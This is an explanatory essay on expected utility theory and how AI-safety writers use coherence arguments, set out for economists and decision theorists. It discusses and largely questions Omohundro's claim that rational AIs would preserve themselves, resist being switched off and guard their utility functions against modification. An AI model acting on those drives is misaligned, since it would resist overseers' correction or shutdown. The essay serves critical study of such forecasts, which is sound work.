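# Utility functions and coherence arguments about AI, as economists and decision theorists read them

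## The argument and the economics it borrows

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and in decision theory, of choice between options whose results are uncertain. The theory gives each possible result a number, its utility, and values an option by weighting those numbers by their probabilities and adding them up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put it on its modern footing in 1944. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have borrowed the theory to forecast how very capable machines would behave. Their forecast rests on what they call a coherence argument, which has three steps:

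1. An agent whose choices do not fit the maximisation of expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning plans that do worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates a dominated strategy with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had refused every trade. This is a loss no matter how much she likes oranges. No single exchange rate can justify all three trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange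 she bought and got only 2 and 3 apples for the ones she sold.

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. The person ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

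Most people who make the argument go beyond its third step and infer that an expected-utility maximiser would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016), gives the shortest version, which is that a machine whose goal is to play good chess plays none once it is off, so it should try to stay on. This is a separate inference, because it assumes that the machine wants future chess games, and expected utility theory doesn't specify what a machine wants. An agent that ranked being switched off above everything else could also maximise expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) uses "goal-directed" for an agent that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and people worry about this informal property.

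### Where the argument came from

Omohundro set out the argument in 2007, while running a company named Self-Aware Systems. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he noted that von Neumann and the economists who followed him had listed conditions that a rational person ought to accept and derived the decision rule from them. Omohundro saw little reason to expect an AI that had developed in some complicated way to obey any such list. He thought it a stronger argument that a system that breaks the conditions wastes resources. He called this waste a vulnerability, meaning that the system uses up space, time, matter or free energy with no benefit from its own point of view. The mathematics is in an appendix to a companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007).

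Omohundro also argued that self-improvement would lead an AI to remove its vulnerabilities. Natural selection, he pointed out, removes irrational behaviour only in situations that animals meet. He had watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper for hours and return every day for a month, because its species had not evolved around shiny bumpers. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would consider every situation in which it might lose resources for nothing and repair itself in advance. He concluded that the economists' model of a rational agent, which describes humans poorly, would describe AIs much better.

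This part of his case has held up least well. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early reply, argued that a theorem about which agents are exploitable does not directly imply that an exploitable AI will be driven to stop being exploitable. The philosopher Adam Bales is also unsure that AIs would modify themselves to avoid exploitation, so in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) he bases the second step of the argument on developers, market selection and other AI systems making machines competent.

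Omohundro derived four "drives" from the idea of a rational agent: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources and to find new ways of raising its utility. A system whose explicit goals conflict with a drive need not follow it, though resisting puts the system at some disadvantage. In a March 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro summarised the economics in one claim: any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or be open to exploitation. He then added a drive to protect the utility function itself, since an altered one would steer all the system's later behaviour towards the wrong things. He allowed three exceptions, where the utility function refers to its own stored value, where it takes up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile, and where adding a taste for revenge would help by deterring attackers.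 According to the abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro (2007) posted on his own site, almost all systems protect their utility functions from modification.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2017 for Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, and it was posted to the forum LessWrong in 2019. It relies less on self-modification and more on what an observer could detect. Its longest example is a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, his decisions fit a fixed price per life, such as $500,000, except perhaps for options too large for the remaining budget. Robert may find such a price repugnant, and he may never have thought of a figure. His choices may also fit more than one price. If he funds every option below $500,000 per life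 and rejects every option above $600,000, with none available in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. Robert is an as-if maximiser, meaning that his choices fit the maximisation of a quantity, whether or not he reasons that way.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about machines is also an as-if claim, and it is more guarded than many restatements of it. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims that if humans cannot catch an AI going in circles, it will look to them as though it had consistent utilities and probabilities. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* restricts its claim in the same way, saying that strong optimisation should eliminate lapses that are simple enough to compute that a human could predict them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes a general pattern in which an agent must be consistent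 in some way or suffer some penalty, and lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as an instance. Economists and decision theorists tend to question that example, because they know the theorem and remember no penalty in it.

### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

The theorem is about an agent's preference relation, which specifies, for any options A and B, whether the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B but not B at least as high as A. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other.

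In the remaining case, the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it is indifferent, it ranks the two options equally, so adding a third new reader should make it prefer the reading option. If it still has no preference, even though it prefers three new readers to two, it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains after one option is slightly improved.

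The options in the theorem are lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A bet on number 5 at European roulette is a lottery, with a 1/37 chance of winning, and so is a surgical operation with known odds of success. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result uses four conditions on preferences between lotteries, the VNM axioms. Textbooks word them in slightly different ways.

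- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other. A saver who can put any two pension plans in order, or call them level, meets this condition for pension plans.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as water likes tea at least as much as water.
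- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when it is low enough. People who cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill accept a minute risk of death for a small gain.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. Someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok would rather toss a coin for Cardiff or staying at home than toss it for Bangkok or staying at home.

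Write u(O) for the number attached to an outcome O. The expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when EU(L) is at least EU(M). Here, "utility function" means such a u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents the agent's preferences. The set of lotteries must be large enough that any two lotteries in it can be the prizes of a third.

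Under the theorem, preferences have an expected-utility representation if and only if they meet all four axioms, so a single preferential gap is enough to rule one out. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that any particular agent, human or artificial, meets the axioms. It also doesn't involve trades or losses, so the claim that an agent loses out by breaking an axiom has to rest on money-pump arguments or on one of the other theorems that writers on AI cite.

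### Building a utility scale

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, with A the best outcome available and C the worst. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To place B, offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise, and vary the probability until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of A, then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

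The scale now gives values to lotteries the agent has not yet considered. An even chance of B or C is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. The axioms justify this arithmetic. The agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise, so by independence it will accept that gamble in place of B inside a larger lottery. Substituting it for B turns the even chance of B or C into a 35% chance of A with C otherwise, which is worth 0.35 on the scale. This last step treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson lists this equivalence as a fifth axiom and remarks, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, that people often forget it.

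The agent will therefore prefer a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise, to an even chance of B or C, because 0.40 exceeds 0.35. If it chooses the other way, it has violated one of the axioms.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we replace u with 10u + 5, A scores 15, B scores 12 and C scores 5. The even chance of B or C is now worth 8.5 and the 40% chance of A is worth 9, so the agent makes the same choice. Any positive multiple of u plus any constant represents the same preferences, but other changes to u do not. Squaring the original numbers, for example, keeps A above B above C but lowers B from 0.7 to 0.49, while a 60% chance of A is still worth 0.6. An agent maximizing the expected value of the squared numbers would therefore choose that gamble over B, whereas this agent prefers B.

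A utility scale therefore represents only an agent's preferences. It has no natural zero, so calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless. Nor can the numbers be used to compare one agent with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can have identical preferences over the same holidays and lotteries even if one would love the best holiday and the other would find it merely the least bad.

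### Three uses of the same axioms

Economists use the axioms mainly to model choice. According to Stefánsson, neoclassical economists have traditionally distrusted claims about people's attitudes unless they could restate them as claims about behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern let them restate claims about a person's utilities as claims about which lotteries that person would pick. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage modelled people who both insure their houses and gamble in casinos, using a utility function for money that curves one way for small sums and the other way for large ones. Many economists add that the function need not correspond to anything in the person's mind.

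A model of this kind has to fit the evidence, and this one often hasn't. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximiser who would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even bet to win $105 or lose $100 must also refuse an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum, however large. Many people would turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would turn down the large one whatever the prize. Behavioural economists have built other theories to describe how people choose. Yet according to Stefánsson, most economists still accept expected utility as the theory of how people ought to choose, which is the question that decision theorists in philosophy work on.

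Those philosophers usually treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another, distinct from the choice it explains. They disagree about whether a rational person's judgements must obey the axioms. Many deny that rationality requires completeness, and some defend the common pattern of choices, named after the economist Maurice Allais, that violates independence. They use money pumps as a diagnostic test. If someone's preferences would lead to a sure loss, that suggests a fault in the preferences, even if nobody ever offers the trades.

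Writers on AI alignment want to forecast how machines that nobody has built yet will behave. Bales therefore treats a preference as a disposition to choose and leaves rationality aside. Showing that an agent would be irrational to break an axiom is not enough to support such a forecast, because irrational agents exist and some of them prosper. The forecaster has to show that whatever produces the machine would also remove the violation. In principle, training might also instil a condition that rationality never required. An economist's confidence in the axioms as a model, or a philosopher's confidence in them as a standard, therefore does not carry over to the forecast without further argument.

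### The checks, in order

Bales divides the argument into three premises: that an agent that violates any of the axioms is exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps predict its behaviour. Each premise combines questions that are easier to answer separately. Someone judging or writing a coherence argument can take them in this order.

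1. What does the writer mean by "utility function"? Robert's price per life is a summary of his choices. The utility function that Omohundro's AI locks away for safety is an object inside the machine.
2. What does the cited theorem prove, and does it mention losses at all?
3. Does an agent that breaks transitivity, independence or continuity have to lose something, or can it decline the bad trade when it sees it coming?
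4. Does an agent with preferential gaps have to lose anything? Completeness needs its own answer, because an agent with a gap has no preference that pushes it into the trade.
5. What are the outcomes to which the utility function gives numbers? Amounts of money leave room for a prediction to fail, as Rabin's result shows. If an outcome may be the agent's entire history of actions, some utility function fits anything it does.
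6. Would the training of an AI make it coherent, and would a coherent AI then seek power or resist shutdown?
7. Do the choices of existing language models fit a utility function, and could the test have come out otherwise?

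## Which meaning of "utility function" is in use

People who argue about coherence use "utility function" to mean at least seven things. Evidence for one often isn't evidence for another, so an argument can go wrong if it establishes a utility function in one sense and then draws a conclusion that depends on a different sense. In the table below, Robert's price per life is an as-if description, while the utility function that Omohundro's AI protects from modification is a programmed objective.

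| Sense | Evidence that would establish it | Changes that make no difference | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal ranking of sure outcomes | Consistent choices between guaranteed outcomes | Any change that keeps the order | Other choices between those outcomes, but no choices between gambles |
| VNM scale for lotteries | Choices between lotteries that fit the four axioms | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Choices between new lotteries over the same outcomes |
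| As-if description | A good fit to observed choices, preferably including some that the observer did not use in the fitting | Any change that implies the same choices | Similar choices in similar situations, if the pattern lasts |
| Internal quantity that causes choices | Altering the quantity alters the choices | Depends on how the mechanism uses the numbers | Choices wherever the same mechanism is at work |
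| Reward signal | The training code and its logs | Multiplying every reward by the same positive number; adding a constant can matter | Which behaviour the training favoured |
| Programmed objective | Source code that picks options by their score | Depends on the decision rule in the code | What the system will pick, given its beliefs and the options it considers |
| Measure of welfare | An account of what makes a life go well, with signs such as reported satisfaction | To compare people's gains, everyone's numbers must keep a common unit | How well off someone is, which may differ from what they choose |

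Where "utility function" appears without a label, it keeps its earlier meaning of an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents an agent's preferences.

### Ranking outcomes and ranking gambles

An ordinal utility function records only how an agent ranks guaranteed outcomes. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 record that ranking, and so do 1, 0.49 and 0, or 1,000, 3 and −8. A ranking is enough for much of the economics of consumer choice, where shoppers know what is in each basket.

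Choices between gambles depend on more than the ranking of outcomes. In the earlier example, the agent with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 preferred B to a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. An agent with the squared utilities would take the gamble. Both agents make the same choices between guaranteed outcomes, but they choose differently when offered B or a gamble between A and C in which the chance of A is between 49% and 70%.

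A VNM scale fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. For the first agent, the gap from C to B is 70% of the gap from C to A on every permitted scale, whereas squaring the utilities changes it to 49%. The 70% describes the agent's choices between gambles and doesn't necessarily measure strength of feeling. An agent might require a 70% chance of A before giving up B because it likes B nearly as much as A, or because it dislikes taking risks.

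Even the rule against squaring assumes that we value a gamble by averaging the numbers themselves. We could keep 0.49 for B if we took the square root of each number before averaging, since B would then count as 0.7 and the gamble as 0.6. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, allow that any order-preserving change to a VNM function may arguably still represent the same preferences, if one sets aside structural constraints such as this averaging rule. A utility of 0.7 therefore means little unless the writer also gives the rule for combining utilities with probabilities.

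The pizza example from the previous section involves no gambles. An argument that only rules out circular preferences supports an ordinal ranking at most, and a writer who wants a VNM scale has to add an argument about risk. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses utility in another sense in its fruit example, where utilities of 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 0.5 for a plum set exchange rates. Doubling all three utilities leaves these rates unchanged, but adding 1 to each would make an orange worth one and a half apples instead of two.

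### Summaries of choice and causes of choice

Yudkowsky denies that his argument shows there is a utility inside the agent. He writes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that utility "isn't a solid thing, a separate thing". You could measure everything you value against the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds, without mentioning utility. He also says he has not shown that there is a "separate thing 'utility'" that people should pursue instead of what they already wanted.

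Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether preferences and utilities are anything more than a convenient summary of choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the dispute to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Most economists then believed that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson thought this left economics on shaky foundations. He tried to derive consumer theory's restrictions on what people buy from conditions on observable choices alone, but recovered only some of them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker recovered the rest by adding further conditions, and showed that a consumer who meets them all has a utility function that yields the same demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Samuelson's attempt to remove utility from economics thus led to the tools economists now use to fit utility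 functions to observed choices and predict choices from new menus.

Dietrich and List distinguish two philosophical claims that also go by the name "revealed preference". One is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The other is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended strong versions of both in their 2008 paper "The case for mindless economics". But a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Dietrich and List point out that palaeobiologists use fossils and rocks as evidence for theories about how life evolved. Similarly, an economist could accept that choices are the only evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something in the person's mind.

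Mentalism is the view that preferences are real mental states. For the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a person prefers one option to another if they judge it better, taking into account everything they consider relevant. For a state to count as a preference, Dietrich and List require only that it play the right role in motivating action. Their main argument is that scientists normally accept the existence of the things their best theories refer to, as physicists do with electrons, and that the best theories of economic choice refer to preferences. This is a reasonable argument about people, though it is only as strong as those theories. It doesn't directly support claims about the preferences of future AI systems, because nobody has a well-tested theory of how those systems choose.

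Mentalists object that a summary of behaviour cannot explain the behaviour. Suppose a diner orders the vegetarian dish. If preferring it just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" means "she chose it because she chose it", as Beck puts it. Likewise, if a machine's utility function only summarises what it does, including how it resists being switched off, then the function can't explain why it resists. On the mentalist view, a preference is a state that exists before the choice and helps to cause it, so explaining the choice by the preference isn't circular.

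Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that defenders of revealed preference should reject the view of explanation behind the objection and adopt a unificationist one, on which we explain many separate facts by showing that they fit a few patterns. A single utility function that fits a thousand purchases could then explain them without causing them. This would answer the charge of circularity, but a forecaster still would not know whether the pattern will continue when circumstances change.

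Mistaken beliefs are another difficulty for inferring preferences from choices. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who infers preferences from choices alone will conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends the economists, concedes part of this point in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that the theorist must refer to some mental states to describe the options, but holds that a preference can still be a matter of choice between options described that way. Anyone who fits utilities to a language model's answers faces the same difficulty, because the fit depends on how the model interprets each option.

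Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also argues that we should read the preferences in a decision model as descriptions of choices, because people seldom have attitudes as detailed as the model requires. Someone might drink coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No single ranking of coffee and tea fits both days. To recover a consistent ranking, the theorist has to make the options more detailed, such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting", for every circumstance that could affect her choice. But the drinker simply wants the taste of coffee or steady nerves. Thoma adds that, on this reading, the theory applies to any consistent chooser, whatever its psychology, and notes that researchers have already applied it to rats and pigeons. Someone studying an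 AI could use the theory without first deciding whether the AI has desires.

Beck replies that the preference could be the whole mechanism that produces coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if the drinker is aware of only part of it. Suppose an observer has seen her only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea accurately summarizes those choices, but it is wrong about the mechanism and will wrongly predict coffee before a meeting. This seems to me to be mentalism's advantage for forecasting, because a correct claim about the mechanism covers situations that nobody has observed. Such a claim also needs more evidence than a record of choices can supply.

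The same choices can have more than one explanation, as an example from the economist Amartya Sen shows. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may have consistent preferences over combinations of an apple and the selection it came from. If outcomes are described finely enough, some utility function fits any behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, Dietrich and List suggest looking for wider evidence, such as what the guest says or does in other situations.

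Which reading to use may depend on the purpose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that the behavioural reading is essential for saying how they ought to choose. A coherence argument uses a standard for how agents ought to choose to predict how machines will choose. If Okasha is right, that prediction should rest on a claim about what drives the machine, which a theorem that only represents its preferences doesn't provide.

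*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* casts doubt on the whole division by arguing that claims like Dietrich and List's about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. A forecaster would still need to know which inputs such a claim covers, and whether they include the situations that matter, such as an attempt to switch the machine off.

### Objectives and quantities inside a machine

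A programmed objective is the easiest kind of utility function to verify. In a conventional chess program, a programmer can find the code that scores positions and the code that picks the move with the best score. The score both describes the program's choices and helps cause them.

Some theoretical work on AI uses "utility function" in this sense. AIXI is a mathematical model of a general intelligence that chooses actions to maximise a reward it receives from outside. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward with a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations, partly because AI alignment may call for an objective that users can specify. But as they note, developers train frontier systems mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and then use other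 methods, including reinforcement learning. This training doesn't put a utility function at a known place in the code, so if such a system contains one, someone has to find it among the learned weights.

Anyone who claims to have found an AI's internal utility function should show that the network uses it, as well as that it rises and falls with the system's choices. Levine (2026) makes the general point in *Math for AI Safety* that a signal read from inside a network may only be correlated with the feature a researcher is looking for. To show that the network uses the signal, the researcher has to overwrite it with the value it takes on another input and see whether the behaviour changes.

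An internal quantity can also matter in ways that a VNM utility can't. Imagine a program that chooses between options X and Y partly at random, picking X with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y))).

If X scores 0.3 more than Y, the program picks X about 57% of the time. Doubling all the scores raises this to about 65%, whereas doubling all the numbers on a VNM scale would not change the preferences they represent.

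### The reward used in training

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm scores an agent's actions with numbers called rewards and adjusts the agent to increase the rewards it receives. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising expected total reward. However, rewards differ from utilities, even in the arithmetic that applies to them.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, so that the first counts at a half of its value, the next at a quarter, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth

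1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1.

Always taking action 2 is worth less, because the agent also has to survive each step:

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes always taking action 1 worth 0 and always taking action 2 worth 1/3, so the riskier policy now has the higher value. Subtracting 1 from the utility of every complete history would have left the ranking of policies unchanged, but subtracting it from the reward at every step takes more away from long histories than from short ones.

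A reward also doesn't have to become the trained agent's goal. The standard example, which Levine takes from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent no longer headed for it. In the original levels, moving right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the reward gave the training algorithm no basis for favouring one over the other. Someone who watched only those levels would have had the same trouble as the observer who saw the coffee drinker only on quiet days.

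Training uses the reward to adjust the agent's weights. The weights usually stay fixed once the agent is in use, and it can keep acting without receiving any rewards. Levine therefore warns against assuming that an agent trained on a reward will seek that reward, and cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Researchers can't yet reliably predict what it will seek instead. In September 2026 Levine listed a very simple case as an open problem: how likely a two-layer network is to learn "move right" in a one-dimensional version of the coin game.

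### Utility and welfare

An agent need not enjoy its reward or benefit from the outcomes to which it assigns high utility, although the words "reward" and "utility" suggest otherwise. Robert, the hospital administrator, assigns the highest utility to outcomes in which the most patients survive, however they affect his own life.

Adding up VNM utilities across people doesn't measure their joint welfare either. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 for a concert and 0 for a film, while Ben's is 0 for the concert and 1 for the film. The totals are equal, but multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 makes the film's total higher without changing his preferences. We need other evidence about how much each person would gain to say which outing is better for the pair. Dietrich and List note that many economists would refuse to use VNM numbers for this purpose. Utilitarianism is the separate moral view that everyone's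 welfare counts equally, and an AI that maximises expected utility need not be a utilitarian or have any welfare of its own.

### The senses in a text from 2026

Levine's introduction to AI safety is for mathematicians, who are likely to know the VNM theorem better than the debates around it. It uses "utility" and related terms in several senses within a few pages.

- The model agent has a utility function u that assigns a number to each trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states, observations and actions, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. This is a programmed objective, since the agent in the model chooses by it.
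- In the statement of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, u is a VNM scale.
- Levine then suggests that competition may favour agents that are "well modeled as maximizing an objective". This is an as-if description.
- Reinforcement learning, in the next step of the discussion, "encodes an objective explicitly". The objective here is the reward signal, and a footnote adds the warning that the trained agent may not adopt it.
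- "Effective utility" is what a researcher tries to work out from an agent's behaviour. It could be an as-if description or an internal quantity.
- In diagrams of cause and effect, "utility nodes" hold the values on which the agent is scored, for example for curing a patient. The score is part of the set-up, like a programmed objective, and the theorem that Levine discusses there takes it as known.

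Levine also uses a kind of utility that could mislead an economist, because it can't be rescaled freely as a VNM utility can. Some of the agents Levine describes have a "goal distribution", a set of probabilities representing which observations the agent would like to receive, and Levine takes logarithms of these probabilities to get a utility. The agents choose policies by adding this utility to a separate term for how much they expect to learn. Doubling only the utility makes an agent care less about learning relative to its goal, which can change what it does.

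"Effective utility" is the term most in need of rewording. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Levine describes it, tries to deduce from an agent's behaviour "the effective utility that it is maximizing". An economist may read this as a function fitted to choices, while an alignment researcher may read it as the goal inside the machine. The word "the" also suggests that there is only one answer, although Levine later points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Both readers should take the following version in the same way:

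Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's observed choices and an assumption about its beliefs to look for a utility function over specified outcomes. Maximising that function would produce the observed choices, but the agent need not compute it.

A researcher who thinks the agent does compute the function can say so in a separate sentence and give the evidence from inside the network.

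## What the cited theorems prove, and the dispute over "coherence theorems"

The first step of the coherence argument is that an agent that avoids dominated strategies has an expected-utility representation. A theorem that proved this would assume nothing else about the agent's preferences, but Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from the four axioms instead. Writers on AI often cite other theorems alongside it or in its place.

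| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows | Does it involve losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries with stated probabilities meet the four axioms | A utility function | No |
| Savage | Complete and transitive preferences between acts, plus further axioms | Probabilities and a utility function | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Complete and transitive preferences between propositions, plus further axioms | Probabilities and utilities, usually not unique | No |
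| Cox | One number for the plausibility of each proposition, and rules for combining the numbers | Plausibilities that can be rescaled into probabilities | No |
| Dutch book, for beliefs at one time | One price at which the agent will buy or sell each bet | Prices that obey the rules of probability, or a sure loss | Yes |
| Dutch book, for changes of belief | The same, plus a fixed plan for changing prices | Updating by conditional probability, or a sure loss | Yes |
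| Complete class | A utility for each option in each state of the world | Undominated options maximise expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

The Dutch book theorems do involve losses, but they are about beliefs, so the complete class theorem is the only serious candidate in the table.

### Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, but most real choices don't. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem about acts. An act is anything that fixes a result for each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leaves you dry if it rains and burdened if it doesn't. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences between acts meet his axioms, there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the results such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

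Savage derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Suppose one ball will be drawn from an urn of ten numbered balls, and the agent is equally willing to bet on any of them, so that each has a probability of 1/10. If it is also indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if ball 1, 2 or 3 is drawn, then its probability of rain is 0.3. This method fails if the prize is worth more to the agent in some states than in others. An agent that is eager to bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella may think rain likely, or may only think umbrellas useful in the rain. Savage's axioms exclude such cases. They also include the sure-thing principle, which is roughly the counterpart of independence. If two acts have the same result when it rains, the agent's choice between them depends only on their results when it stays dry.

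The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed another version in the 1960s. Here the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would find the news that they are true. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of learning that one of them is true is an average weighted by probability:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If a short train delay has a probability of 0.3 and a value of −1, and a long delay has a probability of 0.1 and a value of −6, then the news that there will be some delay is worth (−0.3 − 0.6)/0.4 = −2.25. Unless an agent's values are unbounded both above and below, more than one combination of probabilities and values fits its preferences, so an observer who knew all of those preferences might still be unable to tell what the agent believed.

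Both results are representation theorems, meaning proofs that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity. An agent that breaks the axioms can't be described this way, but neither theorem implies that it loses anything. Both also assume a complete ranking of the options.

### Cox and the Dutch books

The physicist Richard Cox considered only beliefs. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some evidence, is a single number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A would be given B. With some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that the numbers can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability. For example, odds of 3 to 1 can be converted to a probability of 3/4.

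In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky names this theorem as one of the full-strength coherence theorems that his simpler examples stand in for. But the theorem, as he summarizes it in one sentence, involves no penalty and no preferences. Without preferences, it can't show that anyone has a utility function.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent thinks 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and 0.70 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets. The agent pays 1.30 and collects 1 however the coin lands, so it loses 0.30. If its prices were 0.40 and 0.50, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1.

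Prices that add up to 1 prevent a guaranteed loss. Suppose heads tickets cost 0.60 and tails tickets cost 0.40, and the agent buys x of the first and y of the second, where a negative number means a sale. It gains 0.4(x − y) if the coin lands heads and 0.6(y − x) if it lands tails. At most one of these amounts is negative, so no combination of bets guarantees a loss.

The theorem assumes that the agent will buy and sell at the same price, and will accept together any bets it would accept separately. Without a single price, the result is weaker. An agent that pays at most 0.45 for either ticket and sells neither for less than 0.55 is safe from a sure loss, even though it has no single probability for heads. So even the requirement of exact probabilities depends on an assumption much like completeness.

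A second Dutch book theorem is about learning. The standard rule, called conditionalisation, is that after learning E, your probability for H should be the probability you gave to "H and E" divided by the probability you gave to E. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to a forecast of rain, and 0.4 to the combination of that forecast and a cancelled match. The rule requires it to price cancellation at 0.8 once it hears the forecast, but it plans to use 0.6. A bookmaker who knows the plan can exploit it in three steps:

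1. Sell the agent, for 0.80, a ticket that pays 1 if the match is cancelled, with a full refund if the forecast is dry.
2. Sell it, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if the forecast is for rain.
3. If the forecast is for rain, buy back the first ticket at the agent's new price of 0.60.

The agent loses 0.10 whatever the forecast. If the forecast is dry, the agent gets its refund but loses the 0.10 it paid for the second ticket. If the forecast is for rain, the agent loses 0.20 on the first ticket and gains 0.10 on the second.

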